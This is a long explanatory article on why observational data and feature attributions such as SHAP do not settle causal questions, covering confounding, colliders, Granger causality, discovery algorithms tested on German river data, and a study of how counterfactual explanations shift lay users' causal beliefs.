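Observational probabilities alone never determine all the effects of interventions. For every model, Bareinboim and colleagues can construct another with the same observational probabilities but different effects. If some variable in the original model affects another, they build a model in which one hidden cause sets all the variables and none affects any other, much like the hidden-cause world above. If no variable affects another, they add an effect that leaves the observational probabilities unchanged.

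One of their examples shows how a treatment can have an effect that doesn't appear in the records. Half of all patients are treated, and half recover in both the treated and untreated groups. The treatment may do nothing. But the records would be the same if a quarter of patients would recover only if treated and none of them were treated, another quarter would never recover and all of them were treated, and the rest would recover either way and half of them were treated. In that case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

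Records can still rule out some answers when the outcome is yes or no. In the example, a quarter of patients were treated and recovered, and another quarter were treated and did not recover. The data show only that between one quarter and three quarters of patients would recover if everyone were treated.

The formal theorem covers models with no feedback loops and a finite number of variables, each with a finite number of possible values. The Gaussian worlds illustrate the same problem but fall outside the theorem. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information can be missing by constructing a family of systems in which a fixed-length description is enough to answer every observational question, but the description needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the system's size. This gap remains even with infinite observational data.

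In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) apply the theorem to explainable AI and conclude that structural causal models are almost never identifiable from data. Some causal questions may still be answerable. The theorem allows any model that fits the data, so someone who can justify excluding some of those models may be left with a single answer.

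### What can make an effect identifiable

Under Ni's definition, an effect is identifiable within a class of models if every model in the class that matches the observational distribution gives the same effect. The effect in the Gaussian example is not identifiable because the matching models give 0.6, 0 and many other values. To get one answer, researchers must collect a different kind of data or restrict the class. For instance, knowing that $X$ came before $Y$ would exclude the model where $Y$ causes $X$ but not the one with a hidden cause.

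Under **randomisation**, the experimenter replaces the equation for $X$ with a coin toss that has no connection to anything else. Any remaining relationship between $X$ and $Y$ must be an effect of $X$, so the slopes in the three worlds would be 0.6, 0 and 0.

An experimenter who assigns treatment by tossing a coin doesn't have to assume that the assignment is unrelated to the patients' health. But participants may ignore their assignment or drop out for reasons related to the outcome, and the results may not apply to other people. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that clinical trials often have unrepresentative participants and can quickly become outdated. Experimenters also can't assign many features, such as age.

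Even a perfect trial leaves some questions about individuals unanswered. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment that half of patients need in order to survive and that kills the other half. A trial would show the same survival rate with and without it, as it would for a treatment that does nothing. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), no assumption strong enough to answer all such questions can be verified statistically, even with experiments.

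**Measuring the confounders** can identify an effect without an experiment. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. Hypertension occurs only in resistant people, and doctors give a drug to 90 percent of patients with hypertension and 10 percent of those without it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Their equations imply these survival rates:

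| Patients | Share of population | Survival with drug | Survival without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hypertension | 24% | 100% | 70% |
| Without hypertension | 76% | 2% | 31% |
| All, as recorded | 100% | 74% | 32% |
| All, after adjustment | 100% | 25% | 40% |

In the raw records, the drug seems to more than double survival. But the patients who take it are mostly resistant, and the comparison gives the drug credit for their resistance. The adjustment compares patients within each group, then weights the groups by their share of the whole population:

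$$P(Y\mid do(X=x))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X=x,Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

With the drug, this gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 = 0.25. So 25 percent of people would survive if everyone got the drug, compared with 40 percent if nobody did.

The formula works because resistance influences the prescription only through hypertension. If doctors also responded to something unrecorded, such as how robust a patient looked, the formula could give the wrong answer, and the mistake might not show in the records. The formula also requires both treated and untreated patients in every group. If doctors gave the drug to everyone with hypertension, the records would contain no evidence of how those patients do without it.

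When there are many possible confounders, analysts often use double machine learning. They train one model to predict the feature of interest from the possible confounders and another to predict the outcome from them. They then check whether the two models' prediction errors are related.

Dillon and colleagues simulated a company with 10,000 subscribers. SHAP scores from an ordinary predictive model suggested that advertising raised renewals, although it had no effect. Double machine learning correctly found no evidence of an effect. But it estimated that discounts greatly reduced renewals, when in fact they slightly raised them, because salespeople gave bigger discounts to customers who needed the product less and the data did not include need. The researchers could tell which estimate was wrong only because they had written the simulation.

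Adjusting for too much also causes errors. In the same simulation, sales calls raise renewals partly by leading to further contact with the customer. An analyst who holds this contact fixed misses that part of the effect. Dillon and colleagues still consider it generally safer to adjust when in doubt, since wrong adjustments tend to hide real effects, while omitting needed ones tends to produce false effects. That rule doesn't account for colliders, because holding one fixed can also produce a false effect.

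**Instruments** are useful when some confounders are unmeasured. An instrument is something that changes $X$, has no common cause with $Y$, and affects $Y$ only through $X$. Dillon and colleagues suggest emailing randomly chosen customers to encourage them to try something new in the product. Suppose the email raises the share who try it by 10 percentage points and the share who renew by 2 points. If all the extra renewals come from trying it, and the email discourages nobody from trying it, then trying it raises the renewal rate by 2/10, or 20 percentage points, among the customers whom the email persuaded.

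Randomising the email guarantees that it has no common cause with renewal, but not that it affects renewal only through $X$. If the email also reminds people that their subscription is about to end, and the reminder adds 1 point to renewals, the true effect of $X$ is 10 points, half the estimate. The calculation divides by the change in $X$, so a small side effect causes a large error when the instrument is weak. Data on who got the email, who tried the product and who renewed usually can't show whether the email had such a side effect.

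**Non-Gaussian noise** can reveal the direction of an effect from observational data alone. Suppose that $X$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $Y$ is $0.6X$ plus independent noise of 0.8 or −0.8. The variances are still 1 and the correlation is still 0.6, but now there are only four possible cases:

| X | Noise | Y | X − 0.6Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1.12 |
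| −1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.12 |
| −1 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −0.16 |

Predicting $Y$ from $X$ leaves an error of 0.8 or −0.8, equally often, whatever $X$ is. Predicting $X$ from $Y$ leaves an error that is small when $Y$ is far from zero and large when $Y$ is close to zero. These data therefore cannot come from a model in which $Y$ causes $X$ and $X$ equals a function of $Y$ plus independent noise. The error in the last column has zero correlation with $Y$, so a test for correlation would not detect that the error depends on $Y$.

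This is the idea behind LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model. *Generalization of LiNGAM that allows confounding* (2024) states that when two variables have a linear relationship and no confounder, the causal direction is identifiable if and only if at least one noise term is non-Gaussian.

The other conditions are harder to establish. A hidden common cause adds the same noise to both variables, so the basic method no longer recovers the effect. Measurement error causes similar problems. Ni warns that even if all the assumptions hold, nearly Gaussian noise gives little information about causal direction in a finite sample. *GaussDetect-LiNGAM* (2025) also notes that real noise is often non-Gaussian in ways that researchers cannot reliably detect.

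Other assumptions about noise can be just as easily broken. Ni describes a result that identifies causal direction in Gaussian data if all the noise terms have the same variance and there are no hidden causes. An effect then varies more than its cause. For example, with a slope of 0.6 and noise of variance 1, the cause has variance 1 and the effect 1.36. But this difference depends on the units, and analysts routinely remove it by rescaling every variable to variance 1.

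### Why more data and better predictions don't help

In the three-worlds example, an analyst with 100 records can estimate the correlation with a standard error of about 0.064. A million records reduce that to about 0.00064. The analyst then knows that the correlation is very close to 0.6, but still doesn't know whether raising $X$ would change $Y$.

A more accurate model doesn't settle this either. If $Y$ is a disease and $X$ is one of its symptoms, the developer could add ten more symptoms to the model, each related to the disease in the same way but with its own independent noise. The mean squared error would fall from 0.64 to about 0.14, but suppressing any of the symptoms would still leave the disease unchanged.

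Facebook's advertising data show how large the problem can be. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) examined 663 randomised advertising experiments with about 7.9 billion observations. The experiments gave the true lift, meaning the percentage by which the ads increased an action such as a purchase. They then ignored the control groups and tried to recover the lift by comparing users who saw an ad with eligible users who did not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 user features, using deep learning both with double machine learning and with matching of users who were about equally likely to see the ad.

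| Type of action | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the better method gave a median lift almost five times too high. Facebook's system picks an ad for a user partly by predicting whether they will respond, so the people who see an ad would often have bought more anyway. The system chooses by auction each time it can show an ad, and the platform does not keep all the information used in that choice.

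Gordon and colleagues therefore call this "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem.'" The data lack particular variables, and adding billions of rows without those variables would not replace them. Gordon and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla that used detailed records of individual bids to recover an experimental result from observational data. So observational methods can work when the data include what determined who got the treatment.

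### A kidney-disease model with known causes

The same problems affect what people read into SHAP scores. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, demonstrated this by simulating patients whose diseases had known causes. In the simulation:

- smoking causes hypertension, which causes kidney disease;
- age causes kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease make people more likely to be in hospital;
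- diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on kidney disease.

The imaginary hospital wants to predict which patients have kidney disease. It records smoking, hypertension, age and insulin, but not diabetes. Carriero and colleagues trained an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, on 20,000 simulated patients and tested it on another 100,000.

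The model performed well, with an AUROC of 0.80. This means that 80 percent of the time, it predicted a higher risk for a random patient with kidney disease than for a random patient without it. It was also well calibrated, so its predicted risks matched how often the disease occurred. The researchers then used TreeSHAP to compute SHAP values for the 20,000 training patients, taking the reference value from a random 5,000 of them. The SHAP values for three of the four features gave a misleading picture of the causes.

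Smoking contributed least to the predictions, although it causes kidney disease. All of its effect goes through hypertension, a mediator that is also an input to the model. Given a patient's blood pressure status, smoking adds little or nothing to the prediction. Someone who read the low score as a causal effect would wrongly conclude that quitting doesn't protect the kidneys.

Age had the wrong sign, with older patients getting lower predicted risks. The data contain only hospital patients, and being in hospital is a collider because age and kidney disease both make it more likely. Selecting on a collider can reverse a relationship. Suppose 10 percent of 1,000 younger people and 20 percent of 1,000 older people have kidney disease, and half of those with the disease are in hospital. Suppose also that 2 percent of the younger people without the disease and 20 percent of the older people without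 it are in hospital for other reasons. The hospital then has 68 younger patients, of whom 50 have kidney disease (74 percent), and 260 older patients, of whom 100 do (38 percent). Older people are twice as likely as younger people to have kidney disease in the population, but about half as likely among hospital patients.

Insulin had the strongest association with kidney disease, although it has no effect on the disease. Patients on insulin have diabetes, which the data did not record, so the prescription was the best available sign of it. Changing the insulin entry from yes to no would lower the predicted risk. Taking a patient off insulin would also lower the prediction, but it would probably harm the patient and would not protect their kidneys.

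Carriero and colleagues designed the simulation to contain these three patterns, so it cannot show how common they are, but it shows that a model can be accurate and well calibrated on a large test set while its attributions are misleading about the causes. This problem does not come from a fault in SHAP. Carriero and colleagues note that a fully transparent model would have learned the same associations, and that reading its regression coefficients as causal effects would be the same mistake.

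Similar mistakes are easy to make in real studies, where there is no known answer to check against. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, reviewed models that predict when an inflamed gallbladder has begun to die. In one study, SHAP picked out low potassium or sodium, which 87.7 percent of patients with the condition had, compared with 48.1 percent of the others. Wang and colleagues call this a model-associated predictor, not a newly discovered risk factor. The association might reflect how ill the patients already were, the treatment they had received or when the hospital took the blood sample. The study also included only patients who had surgery, which can distort associations just as hospital admission did for age.

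*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of research on sepsis in intensive care, raises the same concern about vasopressors, drugs that increase blood pressure. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, so a high dose can predict death without causing it, much as insulin predicted kidney disease.

### What the scores still describe correctly

The kidney model's attributions still describe the model accurately. It relied heavily on insulin and very little on smoking, and it lowered its risk estimate for older patients. Carriero and colleagues include auditing and generating hypotheses among the legitimate uses of such explanations. Cinà and colleagues, writing in the same journal, agree that an explanation has a causal meaning only if the model does. They defend explanations mainly as a way to keep control over a model, for example by finding biased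 results for some groups of patients.

They also argue that developers can use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before paying for a trial. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, likewise says that explanations are useful for exposing implausible behaviour. But given the result for age, a doctor who knows that kidney disease becomes more common with age might reject the model, even though its use of age was right for that hospital. To judge whether a score is plausible, a reviewer has to consider who is in the data and how they got there, as well as what causes the disease.

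Attributions are more reliable for finding leaks, where a model has used information that won't be available when it makes real predictions. Wang and colleagues warn that some predictors in the gallbladder models, such as findings during an operation, may not exist yet when an emergency department needs the forecast. A high score for such a finding would reveal the problem, whatever the finding's causal role. A low score is less conclusive because attributions can be poor at revealing shortcuts, as the experiment with watermarked cat and dog pictures showed.

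Surprising scores can also lead people to a missing variable. In Dillon and colleagues' hypothetical subscription example, customers who reported more bugs seemed more likely to renew. The analysts asked their business counterparts why and learned that people who value the product use it more and therefore report more bugs. For the kidney model, the high score for insulin could prompt the hospital to start recording diabetes. It could also alert the hospital that if doctors began to treat diabetes with other drugs, the model would underestimate the risk for patients who no longer had an insulin prescription.

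## Why the order of events in time does not settle causes

An effect cannot come before its cause, so if $X$ always comes before $Y$, $Y$ does not cause $X$. But a hidden cause can affect $X$ before it affects $Y$, so $X$ may come first every time and still have no effect on $Y$. For example, falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading before it helps bring on a storm, but changing the reading would not affect the storm.

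### Granger causality

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test for time series, which record the same variables at many points in time. As Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, explain, the test compares two forecasting equations:

$$Y_t=\sum_{q=1}^{Q}a_qY_{t-q}+\text{error}$$

$$Y_t=\sum_{q=1}^{Q}a'_qY_{t-q}+\sum_{q=1}^{Q}b_qX_{t-q}+\text{error}$$

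The upper equation forecasts $Y$ from its own last $Q$ values, and the lower one adds the last $Q$ values of $X$. If adding $X$ reduces the forecast error by more than chance would explain, $X$ Granger-causes $Y$. When other series are available, the analyst adds their past values to both equations, so that $X$ Granger-causes $Y$ only if it still improves the forecast.

This is a definition of usefulness for forecasting. Butler and colleagues contrast it with the definition based on interventions. Roughly speaking, the two agree when the data include every common cause and effects take at least one time step to appear.

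### A hidden driver

Suppose a hospital wants to forecast its weekly admissions, $Y$, and has figures for local sales of cough syrup, $X$. New infections, $Z$, drive both, but nobody records them. People with an infection buy syrup a week later, and some of them go to hospital a week after that. With every series measured as a difference from its average, the equations are:

- $Z_t$ := noise with variance 1
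- $X_t$ := $Z_{t-1}$ + noise with variance 0.25
- $Y_t$ := $Z_{t-2}$ + noise with variance 0.25

The noise is white (each week's value is independent of all the others), so past admissions do not help forecast this week's, and the error variance is the full variance of $Y$, 1.25. Last week's sales, however, came from the same infections as this week's admissions. Their covariance with admissions is 1 and their variance is 1.25, so their best weight is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Using them reduces the error variance to 1.25 − 0.8 = 0.45.

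| Data used to forecast admissions | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Past admissions | 1.25 |
| Past admissions and syrup sales | 0.45 |
| Past admissions and infections | 0.25 |
| Past admissions, infections and syrup sales | 0.25 |

Syrup sales therefore Granger-cause admissions. Past admissions do not improve the forecast of sales, since sales respond to more recent infections, so the test finds Granger causality in only one direction. But if every pharmacy stopped selling the syrup, the forecast would fall and admissions would stay the same.

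The last two rows show that recording infections would solve the problem, because sales then add nothing to the prediction. Collecting more years of the same two series would not solve it. If all the noise is Gaussian, the data look exactly as they would if sales were pure noise with variance 1.25 and admissions were $0.8X_{t-1}$ plus noise with variance 0.45. In that case, an extra unit of syrup sales would cause admissions to rise by 0.8.

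### Other ways timing can mislead

Like hidden causes, infrequent measurement makes it hard to infer causes from the order of events. Suppose that advertising on one day raises sales the next day, and that a company's daily advertising varies at random. An analyst who records both series only on Mondays will find no link, because Monday's sales depend on Sunday's advertising. In weekly totals, six of the seven daily effects fall in the same week as the advertising, so the two series rise and fall together and lose most of the information about which came first. Butler and colleagues cite a proof that data sampled too slowly do not determine the causal structure.

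If a cause takes effect within a single time step, both variables change in the same row of the data, and the analyst cannot tell from time order which affected the other.

Delays can also vary. Rivers flow faster when they are full, so a rise upstream takes less time to reach a downstream station during a flood than in a dry summer. An equation with one fixed weight for each delay can only average over these conditions. If the longest delay exceeds $Q$, the equation misses the effect.

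Many series also change slowly, so two unrelated ones can drift upwards together for months by chance. If each series keeps 95 percent of its previous value at every step, 1,000 observations contain about as much information about their correlation as 51 independent pairs. Including $Y$'s own past in both of Granger's equations largely corrects for this if $Q$ is large enough.

Measurement noise can make an effect look like a cause. Suppose the hospital does record infections, but with an unreliable test, and infection levels persist from week to week. Past admissions contain extra information about how many people were really infected. Adding them improves the forecast of next week's infections, so admissions Granger-cause infections.

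The test can also miss a real cause. Butler and colleagues give an example with no noise at all:

$$X_t=3.9X_{t-1}(1-X_{t-1}),\qquad Y_t=3.7Y_{t-1}(1-Y_{t-1}-0.2X_{t-1}).$$

Here $X$ affects $Y$, and $Y$ does not affect $X$. But anyone who knows two successive values of $Y$ can work out $X$, so $X$ adds nothing to a forecast based on $Y$'s own past. Butler and colleagues conclude that the test would report a false link from $Y$ to $X$. By Granger's definition, though, there should be no link in either direction, because $X$'s own past also predicts $X$ perfectly. The mistake is therefore to miss the effect of $X$ on $Y$. Convergent cross-mapping can find such links from traces of $X$ in the history of $Y$, but it is sensitive to noise, and a strong hidden driver can still make its results wrong.

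### PCMCI and VARLiNGAM

Newer algorithms address some of these problems. PCMCI, short for Peter and Clark momentary conditional independence, is designed for many series that each change slowly. It works in two stages:

1. For each variable, it starts with the past values of all the variables as possible causes. It discards a candidate if that candidate is independent of the variable once some of the stronger candidates are held fixed. The survivors form a draft list of causes, $\mathcal B$.
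2. It then tests every possible link again, holding fixed the draft causes of both ends.

In the second stage, the algorithm removes the link from $X_i$ to $X_j$ at a delay of $\tau$ if

$$X_{i,t-\tau}\ \text{is independent of}\ X_{j,t}\ \text{given}\ \mathcal B(X_{j,t})\setminus\{X_{i,t-\tau}\}\ \text{and}\ \mathcal B(X_{i,t-\tau}).$$

Holding the other causes of $X_j$ fixed removes links that those causes can explain. Holding the causes of $X_i$ fixed, including its own past, prevents slow drift from looking like an effect. If the hospital recorded infections accurately, PCMCI would hold them fixed and drop the link between syrup sales and admissions, because the two would then be unrelated. Without infections in the data, PCMCI cannot hold them fixed, so it keeps the link.

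PCMCI assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that effects do not cancel exactly, and that the causal structure stays the same over time. The analyst must also choose a suitable test of independence and a long enough maximum delay. A variant called LPCMCI allows for hidden causes and can sometimes mark a link as due to one, but it requires much more computation and does not identify the hidden cause. With only the sales and admissions data, it could not tell the two explanations apart either, because both fit the data equally well.

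VARLiNGAM deals with effects inside a single time step. It combines an ordinary forecasting model with LiNGAM, the method from the previous section that infers causal direction from non-Gaussian noise. Suppose advertising, $A$, persists from week to week and raises sales, $S$, within the same week:

$$A_t:=0.5A_{t-1}+e_t,\qquad S_t:=0.6A_t+u_t.$$

Replacing $A_t$ in the sales equation gives $S_t = 0.3A_{t-1} + 0.6e_t + u_t$. A forecasting model that uses only past values therefore puts a weight of 0.3 on last week's advertising, although advertising has no direct effect on the following week's sales. Its forecast errors are $e_t$ for advertising and $0.6e_t+u_t$ for sales. VARLiNGAM applies LiNGAM to these errors and, if the noise is non-Gaussian enough, recovers the same-week effect of advertising on sales, 0.6. It then subtracts the part of the delayed effect that passes through this week's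 advertising, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, from the weight of 0.3, which correctly leaves a direct delayed effect of zero.

The method assumes linear effects, independent noise and no hidden common causes. It uses non-Gaussian noise only to identify effects within the same week, so it would still estimate that cough syrup sales raise admissions by 0.8 a week later.

### A test on German rivers

Researchers usually test these algorithms on simulated data, because the true causes in real data are rarely known. Rivers are an exception, since water flows from one measuring station to the next. In *CausalRivers*, Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of river flow at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria, taken every 15 minutes from 2019 to 2023. They built the true graph from state agency records, remote sensing, Wikipedia pages on individual rivers and manual work, and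 checked every link by hand. An arrow runs from each station to the next one downstream.

They then ran the algorithms on thousands of small groups of stations in eastern Germany. For comparison, they included a rule that uses no information about time and assumes that the river that is smaller on average flows into the bigger one. The scores below are AUROCs for ranking true links above false ones, so guessing scores 0.50. "Linear Granger" is a simple forecasting model of the kind described above.

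| Group of stations | Linear Granger | VARLiNGAM | PCMCI | Size of river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five connected stations | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Five stations in a single chain | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Ten stations in two unconnected groups | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Three stations, common source removed | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Five stations, common source removed | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

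For five connected stations, the size rule did as well as VARLiNGAM and better than PCMCI. It also beat a rule based only on timing, which used the delay at which two stations correlated most strongly and scored 0.71. For chains of three stations, linking each river to the next larger one scored 0.81, higher than any of the discovery algorithms. This rule would be useless in most other fields, but it shows that a simple fact about the subject can add a lot to five years of measurements.

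The last two rows come from places where a river splits. The researchers removed the station above the split, so the branches have a hidden common cause. The scores in these rows are lower than those for five connected stations, except PCMCI's, which are about the same. The set with three stations has only 24 groups, so its figures are rough. Rain is also a hidden common cause throughout the data, because a storm can raise many rivers at once.

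In the part of the Elbe region where they also had flood data, the researchers compared results from the full five years with results from one month with almost no rain. PCMCI's score rose from 0.60 to 0.69 in the dry month, as one would expect if rain had been causing some of its errors. But VARLiNGAM's score fell from 0.72 to 0.67, and the linear Granger method's score hardly changed.

The algorithms would probably do worse in practice than these scores suggest, because the researchers reported each one with its best settings and needed the true graph to find them. An AUROC also does not determine how high a link's score must be before an analyst should believe the link exists.

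### Breaking the assumptions one at a time

River data violate several assumptions at once, so it is hard to tell which violation caused which mistake. In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) therefore generated time series from known equations and violated each assumption separately. They tested ten algorithms against 33 kinds of violation, each at five levels of severity, in about 30 million runs.

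The score is the number of missing and false links divided by the number of true links. A perfect result scores 0, and an algorithm that reports no links scores 1. Each result uses the cut-off that gave the lowest score, which again makes the algorithms look better than they would in practice. The table covers delayed effects, and an algorithm had to get both the link and its delay right.

| Condition | Linear Granger | VARLiNGAM | PCMCI |
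|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all violations | 0.424 | 0.408 | 0.601 |
| The same, with the maximum delay set too short | 0.782 | 0.784 | 0.865 |
| Hidden causes that reach several series in the same step | 0.053 | 0.067 | 0.381 |
| A hidden series that acts with various delays | 0.456 | 0.384 | 0.896 |
| Random shocks shared by all series | 0.407 | 0.260 | 0.488 |
| Measurement noise shared by all series | 0.395 | 0.425 | 0.905 |
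| Shared shocks and shared measurement noise | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.989 |

Stein and colleagues warn against comparing the violations directly, so these results don't show which ones do the most harm. The researchers set the severity of each violation separately, in most cases increasing it until a simple correlation method did no better than chance, and a different scale would give different numbers.

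Even so, setting the maximum delay too short nearly doubled the average error of the linear Granger method and VARLiNGAM, while setting it too long did little harm. When all the series shared both shocks and measurement noise, the three algorithms did barely better than reporting nothing.

The two kinds of hidden cause also had very different effects, and the cough syrup example suggests why. The false link between sales and admissions appeared because infections affected sales before admissions. If infections had affected both in the same week, sales and admissions would have correlated within that week, but last week's sales would not have predicted this week's admissions.

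VARLiNGAM had the lowest average error of the ten algorithms for delayed effects, and PCMCI had the highest, slightly worse than simple correlation at 0.582. For effects within a single time step, VARLiNGAM's average error was 0.692. The lowest was 0.515, from Dynotears, which searches for a sparse set of linear links that fits the data well. The study did not test slow sampling, partly because the true graph can depend on the time scale.

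Averaging the algorithms' results reduced the error for delayed effects to 0.387. On 500 groups of stations from the river data, the average had an error of 0.659, compared with 0.715 for the best single algorithm and 0.978 for PCMCI. An error of 0.659 still means about two mistakes for every three true links. Averaging also cannot remove a mistake that all the algorithms share, such as crediting cough syrup when nobody has recorded infections.

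### Regime changes as substitute experiments

Researchers who cannot experiment may be able to use changes that happened anyway. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares the same series in several environments, such as regions or periods. In its example, the sales of two products move together because of consumer sentiment, which nobody records. A promotion in one region might change how strongly one product's sales affect the other's, while the influence of sentiment stays the same. A forecasting weight that changes between regions could therefore indicate a real link.

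In environment $k$, they write the forecasting weight of one series on another as

$$a_k = W + \Gamma + \Delta_k,$$

where $W$ is the real effect, $\Gamma$ is the part due to hidden causes, and $\Delta_k$ is the change in that environment. Their method, GRACE, tries to find the $\Delta_k$ without being told where anything changed. In the linear case, they prove that it can do this if the change is large enough and occurs in at least one environment but fewer than half of them. In a simulation with five environments, they reduced a weight of 0.5 to 0.05 in some of them. GRACE estimated the shared weight at 0.49 with one altered environment and 0.36 with two. With three, it gave 0.07, because the altered environments had become the majority.

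To conclude that a change proves a real link, Zhang and colleagues must assume that outside changes can alter existing links but not create new ones, and that $\Gamma$ is the same everywhere. The second assumption could easily fail. In the cough syrup example, the weight on last week's sales is $\mathrm{var}(Z)/(\mathrm{var}(Z)+0.25)$. If an epidemic raises the variance of infections in one region from 1 to 4, the weight there rises from 0.80 to 0.94. Under GRACE, this rise could count as proof that syrup sales affect admissions, although only the hidden cause has changed.

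Zhang and colleagues also tested GRACE on their own selection of the German river data. On groups with a missing common source, it had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.86 for the next best method and 0.51 for a basic Granger test. But GRACE also estimates hidden variables directly, so this result does not show that the regime changes explain its higher score. On the Elbe flood data, GRACE barely led the next best method, 0.779 to 0.775. The researchers point out that floods are not controlled interventions. During a flood, the rain changes as well as the rivers, and rain is one of the hidden causes.

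### Attributions over past values

Explaining a forecasting model's output raises the same problem as explaining the output of other predictive models. The inputs are past values, so an attribution divides the forecast among time steps as well as variables. Because the scores have dates, people can easily read them as a history of what led to the outcome.

The hospital's best model for admissions is $0.8X_{t-1}$. If last week's syrup sales were 2 units above average, the forecast is 1.6 above average, and last week's sales have a Shapley value of 1.6. The interventional and conditional Shapley values are equal here because last week's sales are independent of all the other inputs. The attribution is correct, and the syrup sales came before the admissions, but they did not cause them.

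Even when an input is a real cause, the event that mattered may have happened on a different date. Suppose that 90 percent of any excess over average weekly admissions carries over to the next week. Five weeks ago an outbreak raised admissions by 10, and the excess has shrunk by exactly a tenth each week since. A model that takes the last five weeks as inputs needs only the most recent one, when the excess was 6.56, to forecast an excess of 0.9 × 6.56 = 5.9.

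| | 5 weeks ago | 4 weeks ago | 3 weeks ago | 2 weeks ago | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess admissions | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Interventional score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Conditional score | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The interventional scores give all the credit to last week's admissions, the only value the model uses. The conditional scores are equal because any one of the five values is enough to work out the forecast. Neither set of scores singles out the week of the outbreak. Last week's admissions are a mediator that passes on the effect of the outbreak, as hypertension passed on the effect of smoking in the kidney-disease model.

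An attribution can also miss a real cause because of what the model forecasts. Most models forecast a single expected value, but some causes change only how much the outcome varies. In financial markets, for example, turbulence in one asset can make another more volatile without changing its average return. Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026) tested this in *Mask2Cause* with a neural network that learns how much each series may influence the forecasts of the others. They scored possible causes by the strength of these connections.

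In simulated data where causes affected only the variance, a network trained to minimise squared error had an AUROC of 0.521, close to guessing. A version that also forecast the variance had an AUROC of 1.000. The attribution scores in these tests were learned connections, not Shapley values, but neither method can reveal a cause if using it would not lower the model's training loss. Muhammad and colleagues also found the opposite mistake in linear simulations, where scores were higher between series that shared a hidden cause.

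As with the kidney-disease model, the hospital can still use the attribution to anticipate what might make its forecast wrong. If a pharmacy chain halves the price of cough syrup, sales will rise without any new infections, and each extra unit sold will raise the forecast by 0.8.

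## What people conclude from an explanation and what happens when they act on it

An attribution that is right about the model misleads only if someone reads it as a claim about something else. Sarpong and Commey list three unsupported readings, all of which they report have appeared in published applied papers. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. For the first loan applicant, one more dollar in the account raises the forecast by 50 cents, but reading the balance's score of −2,500 this way implies that it lowers the forecast by 2,500 dollars. Another is that the feature with the higher score matters more for the underlying phenomenon, which would make insulin the leading influence on kidney disease in the simulated hospital.

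### What lay readers infer

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether explanations of a model change what people believe about causes in the world. They ran two online experiments with 364 people in the UK and Ireland. Participants considered nine factors in order to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. Some plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree. Others look irrelevant, such as an office plant, or are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse.

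The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. The first group heard nothing about AI. The second learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also got a counterfactual explanation for each factor, which describes how the prediction would have differed if an input had been different. For example, they read that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

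Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, whether employees with each factor would have higher salaries, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to earn more. The first rating concerns prediction and the second concerns causes. People who saw the explanations gave higher ratings for recommending action than either of the other groups. Their ratings of how well the factors predicted salary were no higher than those of people who saw only the prediction. The explanations therefore seem to have changed beliefs about what would raise Tom's pay, but not about what predicts high pay.

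The effect was small, with group membership accounting for about 3 percent of the variation. It did not appear for the degree or for the choice between public and private sector, which people were already inclined to recommend. The instructions also presented the AI system as something participants had found while looking for ways to help Tom, so they naturally took its explanations as suggestions. But a rejected applicant who wants a loan and gets an explanation from the lender is in much the same position.

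The second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first and added a warning for half of the groups. In the warning, people who saw explanations read that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors might not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations were also about correlations. The warning appeared on its own page, and participants saw a reminder before they answered. Among people who saw explanations, it lowered ratings for action to about the level of those who had seen only the prediction.

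That is a good result for a warning of a few sentences, but it did not correct the problem completely. In this experiment, even people who saw only the prediction were more willing to recommend action than people who had heard nothing about AI, and the warning had no detectable effect on them. A single line at the bottom of a letter might also be less effective than a warning that readers see repeatedly.

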